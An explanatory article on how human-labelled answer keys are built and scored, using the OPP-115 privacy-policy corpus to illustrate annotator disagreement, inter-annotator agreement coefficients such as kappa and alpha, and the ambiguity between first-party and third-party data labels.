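# Human labels as ground truth: annotator disagreement, ambiguous categories and assessor error in benchmark evaluation

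## From human judgement to answer key

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare systems. A computer can check some answers by itself, such as whether a program runs. It cannot do this for many questions about language and images, so benchmark makers ask people to label each item, for example as a photograph of a bird, a toxic comment or a paragraph about data security. These people are called annotators, or assessors in search evaluation. Their final labels make up the answer key, and a system's score measures how closely its output matches that key.

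Researchers also call the key a gold standard or ground truth. "Ground truth" comes from remote sensing, which has used the term since the 1960s, as Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*. There it can mean a direct measurement at ground level rather than an interpretation of data from a distance. Using the term for a label that somebody chose after reading a paragraph hides the fact that the label is already an interpretation.

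### The making of OPP-115

OPP-115 (Online Privacy Policies) is a collection of 115 website privacy policies in which law students marked what each company says it does with people's data. Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016) describe it in *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus*. They built it because few internet users read such policies, and software that might read them for users needs labelled examples to learn from. The policies come from US companies in fifteen sectors and total about 267,000 words.

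A small group of privacy experts, public policy experts and legal scholars wrote the categories, trying drafts on real policies and revising them as they went. They settled on ten:

- First Party Collection/Use: how and why the service provider collects user information
- Third Party Sharing/Collection: how others may receive or collect it
- User Choice/Control: what options users have
- User Access, Edit and Deletion: whether and how users can see, change or erase their information
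- Data Retention: how long the company stores it
- Data Security: how the company protects it
- Policy Change: whether and how users learn of changes to the policy
- Do Not Track: whether the site honours a browser signal asking it not to track the user
- International and Specific Audiences: practices that concern only one group, such as children or Californians
- Other: introductions, contact details and anything left over

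Ten law students who had not helped to design the scheme labelled the policies. Three of them read each policy independently, taking 72 minutes on average. They saw the text one segment at a time, in order, with 3,792 segments in all, each roughly a paragraph long. *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale* (2018), a later paper on the corpus by Wilson and colleagues, adds that a section heading appeared only with the segment directly below it, so a student on the third paragraph of a section about advertisers had to remember what the section was about.

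Within a segment, a student could mark zero or more "data practices" from each category. To mark one, the student chose the category, filled in its attributes (such as the type of information or the purpose) and highlighted the words that supported them. Because policies are often vague, students could enter "Unspecified" for any attribute. They marked 23,194 practices in total, about two per student per segment.

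No student labelled whole segments, so Wilson and colleagues derived those labels later from the practices each student had marked. A segment counted as having a category for a student if that student had marked at least one practice of that category anywhere in it. The category entered the answer key if this was true for at least two of the three students. For this step, the researchers replaced Other with three of its sub-labels (introductory text, contact information, practices not covered), which made twelve categories.

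Two students can put a category into the key while pointing at different sentences, and the words the students highlighted overlapped rather little. The key can also contain a combination of labels that no student chose. If one student marks First Party and Third Party, another First Party and User Choice, and the last Third Party and User Choice, each category has two votes and the key lists all three. A category that only one student marked is left out, although Wilson and colleagues wrote, about the finer-grained version of their data, that practices marked by only one or two annotators "have substantial value and merit retention".

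### One label or several

In a single-label task the annotator picks exactly one category per item, and choosing one rules out the rest. OPP-115 is a case of multi-label classification: each item may carry none, one or several of the available labels. Formally, the key for an item is a row of zeros and ones with one place per category. Twelve categories allow 4,096 different rows, of which 212 occur in OPP-115. Segments with several labels are common. In the training data that *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs* (2024) took from the corpus, 54.5% of paragraphs have one label, 32.1% have two and the rest have three or more. (Those shares leave no room for paragraphs without any label, so that version of the corpus probably dropped them.)

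In this multi-label task, every segment poses ten yes-or-no questions, one per category. Across 3,792 segments and three readers that comes to nearly 114,000 questions, which the students answered only by marking what they saw. They marked about two practices per reading, sometimes both from the same category, so on average at least eight of the ten questions were left blank. A blank may mean that the student considered the category and rejected it, or that the student never noticed the half-sentence on retention at the end of a long paragraph about cookies. In a single-label task, an inattentive annotator still leaves a label that somebody can question later, whereas a category missed here leaves only a blank. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, count the presence of several objects or topics in one item as a further source of disagreement.

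Later users of the corpus treat these blanks as definite answers. Hazy Research's *opp115 first party collection use*, a test for language models, consists of 2,094 clauses from OPP-115 and one question: "Does the clause describe how and why a service provider collects user information?" The set is balanced between yes and no. The students never recorded a "no", so the "no" answers must have been inferred from the absence of a label.

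### Scoring a system against the key

Three segments are enough to show the usual measures at work.

| Segment | Labels in the key | Labels from the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First Party, Third Party | First Party |
| 2 | First Party | First Party |
| 3 | Third Party, Data Retention | First Party, Third Party |

The system assigned four labels, and three of them are in the key. *Precision*, the share of assigned labels that are in the key, is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. The key has five labels and the system found three, so *recall*, the share of the key's labels that the system assigned, is 3/5, or 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

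F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by assigning every label to every item (perfect recall, poor precision) or by assigning only its highest-confidence label.

These figures pool all labels before calculating, which makes them *micro* averages. A *macro* average is the mean of the scores for each category. First Party has two hits and one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.80. Third Party has one hit and one miss, for 0.67. Data Retention has one miss and nothing else, for 0. The macro F1 is the mean of the three, about 0.49. A macro average gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, whereas common categories have more influence on a micro average. In the 2016 paper, the best of the three classifiers, a support vector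 machine, had a micro F1 of 0.66, while the mean of its twelve category scores works out at 0.61. That mean includes 0.12 for Data Retention and 1.0 for Do Not Track, which accounts for only 90 of the 23,194 marked practices.

*Exact match* is a stricter measure, the share of items whose whole label set agrees with the key. Only segment 2 matches the key completely, so the score is 1/3. Per-label accuracy is the most lenient measure because it also gives credit for every label that the system correctly left out. With all ten original categories, our three segments involve thirty yes-or-no decisions, and the system got 27 right, or 90%. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance* (2025) reports a similarly wide gap for one model on the same task, with a per-label accuracy of about 0.97 and an exact match of about 0.31. Readers of a multi-label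 study therefore need to check which of these measures "accuracy" refers to.

All of these measures depend on the key being correct. Suppose segment 3 does contain a remark about first-party collection, but only one of the three students noticed it. Restoring that label to the key turns the system's one false alarm into a hit. Precision rises to 1, recall to 4/6, and micro F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, even though the system's output hasn't changed.

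### Why annotators differ

Some differences come from *mistakes*, which are labels the annotator would withdraw on a second look under the same instructions. For example, a student might mean to choose Data Retention but click Data Security. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, list carelessness, misread instructions and interface faults among the causes, and expect training, clearer guidelines and better software to reduce such mistakes.

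*Ambiguity* is a property of the item, or of the category definition, that lets careful annotators choose different labels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taking disagreements into consideration*, examined the individual OPP-115 annotations and found sentences that some students had put under First Party Collection/Use and others had not. One reads, "You can visit our Web Sites without sharing personally identifiable information." It can be read as describing either what the company collects or a choice the visitor has. Better guidelines could dictate which label such sentences get, but the sentences would still be ambiguous.

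Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term *human label variation* for differences between annotators that arise because more than one answer is reasonable, not because someone made a mistake. For example, two people may read the same joke about a religion attentively and still differ over whether it is hateful. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that at most one side can be right. Labels can reasonably vary because the text is ambiguous or because annotators have different values and experience.

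These cases all look the same in the finished data, two marks and a blank. To tell them apart, somebody has to go back to the annotators, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did for *VariErr NLI*. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement makes a second one true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, they judged every explanation, including their own, without seeing who had written it. They failed to reaffirm 221 of their own explanations, spread over 188 items. Much of the variation remained. The average item had 1.76 different labels before this second look and 1.50 after it, counting only labels reaffirmed by at least one annotator who had chosen them.

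One item shows how little can separate a mistake from variation. The first statement said that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement as true, apparently after a misreading, and all four annotators later rejected that label. Another marked it as false and then withdrew the label, though two colleagues found the explanation sound. By the definition above, the withdrawn label is a mistake, but it would have counted as variation if one of those two colleagues had given it.

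The 188 items don't give an error rate for benchmarks in general, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues sampled only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The annotators also saw each other's explanations before judging, so some may have been persuaded to abandon a defensible answer. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two collections of preference data, in which people say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of the disputed cases. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for OPP-115. The students who labelled it highlighted text, which gives some clue to their reasoning, but the procedure Wilson and colleagues describe has no second round in which students could withdraw or defend a label.

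### The single-truth assumption

Scoring against a key assumes that each item has one correct set of labels and that the key contains it. Basile and colleagues challenged this assumption in a position paper, arguing that in many cases more than one answer is correct, and that where only one is, annotators disagree so regularly that it is hard to say which. They pointed to disagreement even in tasks that look objective, such as deciding whether a word is a noun or a verb. A year later, Plank argued in another position paper that researchers build datasets around a single truth, train models towards it and then test them against it, so nothing in the process would reveal that the assumption was wrong. Plank does accept the assumption for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. Like Basile and colleagues, Plank wants evaluation to take account of the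 spread of human answers.

The assumption has defenders and some good arguments in its favour. Even Basile and colleagues credit it with making evaluation automatic and fast. They also describe opposing proposals. Bowman and Dahl wanted to clean biases and artefacts out of the data, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman wanted to test systems only on items where annotators strongly agree. Which side is right for a given benchmark depends largely on whether its disputed items are mostly mistakes or mostly variation in human judgement. Leaving out mistakes does little harm, but leaving out variation removes the hard part of the task, so scores rise because the test is easier.

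Högberg and colleagues extend the challenge to choices made before any annotator sees an item. In one of their examples, a project to classify the surface of Mars, a model reached 74% accuracy with fourteen terrain types. When the researchers sorted the same pixels into five coarser types and trained a new model, it reached 92%. Neither answer key is the true one, and which is more useful depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to distinguish. The same applies to dividing privacy policies into ten categories or twelve.

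Researchers still score new systems against the OPP-115 key. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), Brackin checked a language-model method for classifying policies against the majority labels of 3,726 segments. Accuracy was 81.3% where all three students had agreed and 57.7% where they had not. Brackin concludes that the method struggles where the human experts struggled. But the key is also less reliable on disputed segments, and some of the answers counted as errors may match one student's reading.

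## How agreement between annotators is measured

Benchmark makers check new labels by seeing whether people who work separately give the same items the same labels. They cannot check the labels against a correct key because they will build the key from them. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that if annotators agree, the procedure is *reliable*, meaning that a repeat would produce similar labels. Reliability is necessary for correctness but doesn't guarantee it.

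### Percent agreement and chance

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the percentage of items to which two annotators gave the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a conversation into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
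| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, or 0.70. This number is hard to compare with results from other tasks. Two people who pick at random between two labels agree half the time, but with three labels they agree only a third of the time. A very common label also raises agreement. In Artstein's example, a text has more than 19,000 words and punctuation marks, and about 200 of them report that a gene has been renamed. Two annotators who each marked 200 items in the text, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of it.

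Most coefficients therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator, Ao − Ae, is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator, 1 − Ae, is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. The main difference between the coefficients is how chance agreement is defined.

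*Cohen's kappa* compares two annotators and corrects for the agreement expected if each assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. A labels 30% of utterances as statements and B labels 40%, so the expected agreement is Ae = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. The observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

*Fleiss' kappa* works for any number of annotators by counting the pairs who agree. If c annotators label an item and n of them choose a given label, the agreement on that item is the sum of n(n − 1) over all labels, divided by c(c − 1). When two of three law students mark a category and the third doesn't, one pair in three agrees. Observed agreement, Ao, is the average over all items. Chance agreement, Ae, is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the pooled labels of all annotators. In the example the shares are 35% and 65%,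 so Ae = 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and kappa is about 0.34. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends the older Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, so readers can't tell which coefficient a paper used if it reports only "kappa".

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. De is the average distance between any two labels in the pool, whichever items they came from, so "chance" here means drawing two labels from the pool at random. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. If it is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa (in the example, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.341). On a five-point scale, the researcher can set a smaller distance between 4 and 5 than between 1 and 5. Alpha can also be calculated when some annotators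 skipped items.

The chance model supplies only a baseline and doesn't imply that annotators actually guess. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled baseline for testing reliability, because the aim is to find out how well the procedure would work with other annotators. They also see a use for Cohen's version. For example, an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst will seldom agree, so their advice is hard to reproduce, but an investor has more reason to trust it when they do. In practice the choice rarely matters. Artstein and Poesio needed many attempts to construct an example in which the two coefficients fell on opposite sides of the customary 0.80 cut-off, and the values were 0.7995 and 0.8013.

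### When a category is rare

A category's frequency matters far more. Suppose two annotators judge 1,000 segments for a rare category and then for a common one, and agree on 98% of the segments each time.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 10 | 490 |
| Only A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 970 | 490 |
| Observed agreement | 0.98 | 0.98 |
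| Chance agreement | 0.9608 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |

For the rare category, each annotator says yes to 2% of segments, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. The maximum possible agreement beyond chance is therefore 0.0392, and the annotators achieved 0.0192. For the common category, they achieved 0.48 beyond chance out of a possible 0.50.

Artstein and Poesio show what kappa picks up here. Let d be the share of segments that both annotators mark and e the share that only A marks, with B marking an equal share alone. Then

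kappa = d / (d + e) − e / (1 − (d + e))

The first term is the share of A's marked segments that B also marked, which is 10 out of 20 for the rare category and 490 out of 500 for the common one. The second term is small in both cases (0.01 and 0.02). For a rare category, kappa is therefore close to the share of segments marked by one annotator that the other also marked.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, which many researchers regard as a defect and call the kappa paradox. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the candidate items and agreed on 90.4%. Chance agreement at those rates is 90.5%, so kappa was −0.011. The paper also reports two much higher alternatives, Gwet's AC1 (0.894) and prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK (0.808). But the low kappa reflects how rarely the raters rejected the same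 items. Each rejected about 5% of items, but both rejected only about 0.2%, so when one rejected an item, the other did too in roughly one case in 25. *BanTMedQA* doesn't claim high agreement beyond chance, and it kept only items that both raters had approved, a sensible precaution when raters notice different problems.

PABAK avoids the paradox by treating all labels as equally likely. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models in India, gives the formula as (k × Ao − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of labels. For a yes-or-no question this is 2 × Ao − 1, so both columns of the table above get 0.96, which hides the difference between them. Artstein and Poesio object to this idea of chance because adding labels that nobody uses raises the score. At 70% agreement, the score is 0.40 with two labels and 0.67 with ten. The validators in *RupeeBias* approved nearly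 all the translations they checked, and the paper rates their PABAK values "almost perfect". These values show that the validators seldom disagreed, but they do not show that both would have spotted a bad translation.

If every item in a sample gets the same score, the sample can't show whether the raters would recognise an exception. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1 unless every model received the same score, in which case it is undefined (0 divided by 0). The 14 scores must therefore have been identical, with 0.00 standing for the undefined kappa.

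Kappas for rare categories also depend on very few items. If A and B each changed five answers in the rare column from no to yes, so that they agreed on ten more segments, kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.79. The same number of changes in the common column would raise it from 0.96 to 0.98. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements. Both help most when a category is rare.

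### The OPP-115 figures

Wilson and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa separately for each category of OPP-115, treating the category's presence in each segment as a yes-or-no question. Coverage is the share of segments in which at least two of the three students marked the category.

| Category | Coverage | Fleiss' kappa | Segments with a 2–1 split (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.3% |
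| International and Specific Audiences | 0.07 | 0.87 | 3% |
| First Party Collection/Use | 0.27 | 0.76 | 14% |
| Third Party Sharing/Collection | 0.21 | 0.76 | 12% |
| User Access, Edit and Deletion | 0.03 | 0.74 | 2% |
| Policy Change | 0.03 | 0.73 | 2% |
| Data Security | 0.05 | 0.67 | 5% |
| User Choice/Control | 0.08 | 0.61 | 9% |
| Data Retention | 0.20 (wrong) | 0.55 | – |
| Other | 0.24 | 0.49 | 28% |

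The last column is calculated from the two before it. With three readers and a yes-or-no question, the readers either all agree on a segment or split 2–1. If p is the share of yes answers, the share of split segments is 3 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − kappa). These estimates are rough because they use coverage in place of p, but they show the prevalence effect in real data. The students split over Data Security about a third as often as over First Party, yet Data Security has the lower kappa because it is much rarer.

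The coverage reported for Data Retention can't be right. The students marked that category 370 times, and a segment needs marks from two students to count as covered, so at most 185 of the 3,792 segments qualify, or about 5%. Wilson and colleagues remark on how high the category ranks by coverage, so they accepted the figure. It is unclear whether the same error affected the kappa of 0.55.

Researchers use different standards for an adequate kappa, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of level "little more than a black art". On a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and many medical researchers use, values between 0.6 and 0.8 count as "substantial", so a kappa of 0.76 qualifies. By Krippendorff's stricter convention, common in language research, values above 0.8 are good, and a kappa of 0.76 supports only tentative conclusions, as does any value between 0.67 and 0.8.

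Wilson and colleagues warn that the usual scales for interpreting kappa do not directly apply to their figures, because the students were not asked to label whole segments. Counting two students as agreeing even if they highlighted different sentences raises kappa, while counting an overlooked practice as a "no" lowers it. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

Comparisons between categories are safer, since all ten values came from the same procedure. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Do Not Track and International and Specific Audiences had the highest agreement because their wording is easy to recognise. A paragraph about Do Not Track usually contains those three words. However, the 0.91 for Do Not Track is based on only about forty segments.

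Each kappa is also an average over easy and hard segments. Artstein describes four annotators who rated how well a computer character's replies fitted the conversation. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for direct answers, but 0.10 for replies in which the character evaded the question. The annotators could tell that evasive replies were generally worse, but not which evasive replies were better than others, and the overall figure did not show this. Likewise, the 0.76 for First Party in OPP-115 could come mostly from plain paragraphs headed "Information we collect", with agreement near chance on borderline segments.

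An overall agreement score can hide differences between individual annotators in the same way. In another of Artstein's examples, with five judges, alpha ranged from 0.59 for one pair to 0.80 for another. The OPP-115 kappas pool all the students, so we can't tell from them whether one student read the categories differently from the rest.

### Agreement on sets of labels

A system that classifies OPP-115 has to produce a whole set of labels for each segment, and separate kappas don't show how often the students agreed on the whole set. The segments where the students disagreed about Other may include all the segments where they disagreed about the remaining categories, in which case about 28% of segments are disputed. If the disagreements hardly overlap, the figure could be around 75%, even excluding Data Retention. The ten kappas would be the same either way. They also wouldn't show that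 one student had chosen User Choice where another chose First Party, because the table would record a separate disagreement in each category.

Researchers can compare whole sets of labels using the *Jaccard distance*, which is 1 minus the fraction of their combined labels that two sets share. If one student chose {First Party, User Choice} and another chose {First Party, Third Party, User Choice}, the sets share two of three labels, so the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

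In *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, Passonneau (2006) multiplies the Jaccard similarity by a factor that is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. This is meant to count leaving out a label as less disagreement than replacing it with another. In our pair, the second set contains the first, so the similarity is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and the MASI distance is 5/9, about 0.56.

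The table below adds *Hamming distance*, the share of the ten yes-or-no answers that differ, and exact match, which treats any difference as total.

| Sets compared | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {First Party, User Choice} and {First Party, Third Party, User Choice} | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1 |
| {First Party, User Choice} and {First Party, Third Party} | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |
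| {First Party} and {Third Party} | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hamming distance is the same for the last two rows, although only one of the pairs shares a label. Like per-label accuracy, it counts as agreement every label that neither annotator chose.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that MASI is only a distance and does not correct for chance agreement. Researchers add that correction by using MASI as the distance in alpha. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) does this for recordings that listeners could label with several emotions at once, with the number of listeners varying by recording.

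Suppose two annotators label three segments. For the first, they choose the sets in the top row of the table. Both label the second {First Party} and the third {Third Party}. The average Jaccard distance between their label sets for the same segment is (1/3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/9. The average over all fifteen pairs of the six label sets is 2/3, so alpha is 1 − (1/9) / (2/3) = 0.83. With Hamming distance it is 0.80, with MASI 0.75, and with exact match 0.62. The same labels can therefore pass or fail Krippendorff's thresholds depending on the distance, which is why Artstein and Poesio warn that such values are difficult to interpret, especially when a paper doesn't name the distance it used.

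### One annotator over time

Annotators can also disagree with themselves. Krippendorff distinguishes *stability* (the same person gives the same labels again), *reproducibility* (different people give the same labels) and *accuracy* (the labels match a given standard), as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains. Researchers usually test stability by giving annotators some of the same items again after a delay. This takes time and money, and annotators may do worse the second time because they are tired or bored.

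Few researchers run this test. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found the test in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed wasn't sure anyone had ever run it.

In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news texts by topic twice, without seeing the earlier labels, and reached an alpha of about 0.80 between the two rounds. That only just meets the usual threshold, so it is unsurprising when two different people fall short of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.93 on the same test. It was more consistent than the person, but a model can also make the same mistake about a topic every time.

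Comparing how consistently annotators agree with themselves and with each other can help explain why they differ. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Between annotators, alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The two measures use different scales, so they can only be compared loosely. But careless annotators would be unlikely to repeat their ratings so closely, so most annotators probably had settled but different ideas of what makes two responses similar in meaning.

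Unclear instructions, ambiguous items and differing values can all lower agreement, so low agreement doesn't show that annotators were careless. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators, who then went unpaid. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, new annotators would disagree just as much.

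### Reliability and validity

Harvey and colleagues draw on measurement theory, in which a measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result and *valid* if it is correct. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much is reliable but not valid. All the coefficients above measure reliability.

Merging annotators' labels can make an answer key more reliable without making it more valid. For *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, the researchers randomly split the annotators' labels into halves 1,000 times and checked how often both halves put a text in the same class. This score tends to rise with more annotators per text because individual slips cancel out, whereas agreement between individuals does not depend on the number of annotators. Adding annotators does not correct a misreading that most of them share.

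People with the same background are especially likely to share a bias. Artstein describes a study of medical notes in which annotators with medical training took phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" to express a higher likelihood than lay annotators did. A panel of lay readers could agree closely with one another and still underestimate the likelihood the doctors meant. The readers of OPP-115 were all law students, so their kappas are weak evidence of how ordinary users would read the same policies. Hardy (2025, *All that Glitters*) studied expert ratings of classroom teaching and found racial biases in both the human and the model ratings that standard measures had not revealed.

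Agreement can rise at the expense of validity. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a project that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Speakers kept interrupting each other, and annotators disagreed about whether to mark an exchange once or three times. Expecting this to improve agreement, the team switched to longer stretches of text and marked each exchange once. The new labels could no longer show how often a claim was repeated, even though a jury is likely to be influenced more by hearing a claim about a woman's sexual behaviour five times than by hearing it once.

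Guidelines can have the same effect by settling an open question with an arbitrary rule. Suppose the OPP-115 guidelines had put every sentence about visiting a site without sharing personal information under User Choice. The students would have agreed more often, and kappa would have risen for both User Choice and First Party. The rule would be useful if the only goal were to label similar sentences alike, but a system that chose First Party, the other reasonable reading, would lose points because of it.

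## Deciding whether a label concerns the first party or a third party

First Party Collection/Use and Third Party Sharing/Collection account for 14,186 of the 23,194 practices that the students marked in OPP-115. Wilson and colleagues define the first as "how and why a service provider collects user information" and the second as "how user information may be shared with or collected by third parties". The service provider is the company that runs the website. In principle, an annotator only has to work out who receives the data.

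| What happens to the data | Label that follows from the definitions |
|---|---|
| The visitor gives it to the company | First Party |
| The company passes it to another company | Third Party |
| An advertiser collects it on the company's site | Third Party |
| The company obtains it from another company | First Party |

The last row is awkward because a passage about data obtained from another company will usually mention a third party, so a hurried annotator may pick the label with those words in its name. Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology companies, avoids the problem by treating information gathered from third-party websites and apps as a separate topic, *P9. Collection of user information from third parties*.

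The First Party definition is also odd if taken literally, because it covers only passages that explain both how and why a company collects data. It leaves out use, although "Use" is in the category's name. Hazy Research built its test question from this wording. A language model that answers "no" because a clause explains how but not why the company collects data would be following the instructions and could still be marked wrong.

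### Seven disputed texts

Wang and colleagues print seven short texts from OPP-115 that the students labelled differently. One was labelled Other, User Choice/Control and First Party by different students. Another received a mix of First Party, Third Party and User Choice/Control. Wang and colleagues don't say which texts these two were. For four more, including the remark about visiting a site without sharing personal information, some students chose First Party and others didn't. The students left no explanations, so readers have to infer their reasoning from the wording of the texts.

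The New York Times told readers that they could register or enhance their profile "by linking your Facebook or Google accounts on NYTimes.com". First Party applies if linking an account gives the Times personal details, as the wording about enhancing a profile suggests. An annotator who knows how such logins work may add Third Party, because Facebook learns that its user has an account with the Times. A stricter annotator could mark only User Choice/Control, since the sentence doesn't mention any information. First Party alone is probably the best fit, but it requires inferring that the Times receives personal details.

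Under one games policy, players who use "our websites and games that have dynamic in-game advertising" accept "SCEA's privacy policy". SCEA is Sony Computer Entertainment America, presumably the company "our" refers to, but a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation may take it for an outside firm. An annotator who knows that advertising networks record which adverts a player has seen might mark Third Party, while one who reasons that Sony collects data through its games might mark First Party. Other fits best, because the sentence describes an agreement and no data.

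MediaNews, a newspaper group, tells visitors who don't want to share their "PIN" that they "always have the option to not provide the information" or not to use the websites that require it. "PIN" is probably the policy's abbreviation for personal information. User Choice/Control clearly applies, and First Party is defensible because the statement implies that some of the sites collect this information. The statement doesn't support Third Party, though the verb "share" could mislead an annotator. Here it refers to visitors giving information to the site, whereas "Sharing" in the category's name means that the company passes it on.

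The heading "Sharing Your Information with Other Companies" refers to the company sharing data, so the Third Party label follows from the wording. A strict annotator could still leave the heading unlabeled because it doesn't describe how the company shares anything. Surprisingly, the students disagreed about whether it was First Party. One could argue that sharing data is a way of using it, but the disagreement may come from how Wang and colleagues divided the text, as discussed below.

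The sentence "You can delete cookies using your browser settings" offers a choice and implies that somebody has placed cookies on the visitor's computer. That could be the site, an advertiser or both, so the sentence alone supports neither a first-party nor a third-party label. The heading "What Choices Do I Have?" also supports neither label on its own, though it could take one from the text below it.

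### Why the boundary fails

The cookie sentence is hard to label because it doesn't say who collects the data. Annotators have to decide that when they choose between First Party and Third Party, and the "Unspecified" option covers only details such as the purpose. The scheme therefore has no way to record that a policy mentions data collection without saying who does it.

Other passages describe one act that may need both labels. In a passage from the corpus, available in Hugging Face's *opp 115*, a company runs sweepstakes for outside sponsors and warns that entrants' information "may be shared by us with that third party". The Third Party label clearly applies. The First Party label also applies if implied collection counts, since the company must have received the information before sharing it. But by the same reasoning, almost every passage about sharing would need both labels. If implied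 collection doesn't count, annotators still have to decide whether a phrase such as "the information you provide" explicitly mentions collection. The published definitions don't cover either question.

Even when a policy names the recipient, it may use a vague word such as "affiliates". The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an American industry body, defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. Under DAA guidance, a company controlled by another can count as a first party. *First Parties*, from the Canadian advertising programme YourAdChoices, instead uses "first party" for whoever operates or controls the website the consumer is visiting. If a newspaper passes its readers' addresses to a travel agency with the same owner, the agency could be a first party under the American rule and a third party under the Canadian one.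 Most of the newspaper's readers would probably call it a third party. The OPP-115 category definitions don't mention affiliates.

Companies have a reason to keep such terms vague, since describing their practices precisely may restrict what they can do with the data later (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2021). *Fighting the Fog*, the paper that makes this point, examined the privacy policies of 95 of the most popular websites in the United States after California's privacy law, the CCPA, took effect. Some companies stated that they did not "sell" personal information, while others with apparently similar practices acknowledged that theirs might count as selling. The CCPA defines a "service provider" as a firm that processes data on a company's behalf under a contract limiting what it may do with the data, whereas OPP-115 uses the term for the company that runs the site. Whether a recipient meets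 the CCPA's definition depends on a contract that visitors and annotators cannot read.

Splitting the text can also create apparent disagreements. Wang and colleagues used software to split the students' paragraphs into sentences, and matched each sentence to the highlighted words by position. Suppose one student highlighted the heading about other companies and a following sentence about what the site collects, while another started highlighting one line lower. They would agree on how to label the paragraph, but after the split they would appear to disagree about whether the heading was First Party. Some of the seven disputes may have arisen this way.

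Measuring agreement by whole paragraphs has the opposite effect, since students who highlighted different sentences still counted as agreeing. This probably helps explain why kappa was 0.76 for both categories despite such disputes.

### Privacy experts disagree as well

If the students had only lacked training, experts should do better. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues (2015) gave privacy policies from e-commerce, news and entertainment companies to three groups: privacy experts, graduate students of law and public policy, and crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks), who stood in for typical internet users. Each group answered nine basic questions about the policies, on matters such as collecting, using and keeping data.

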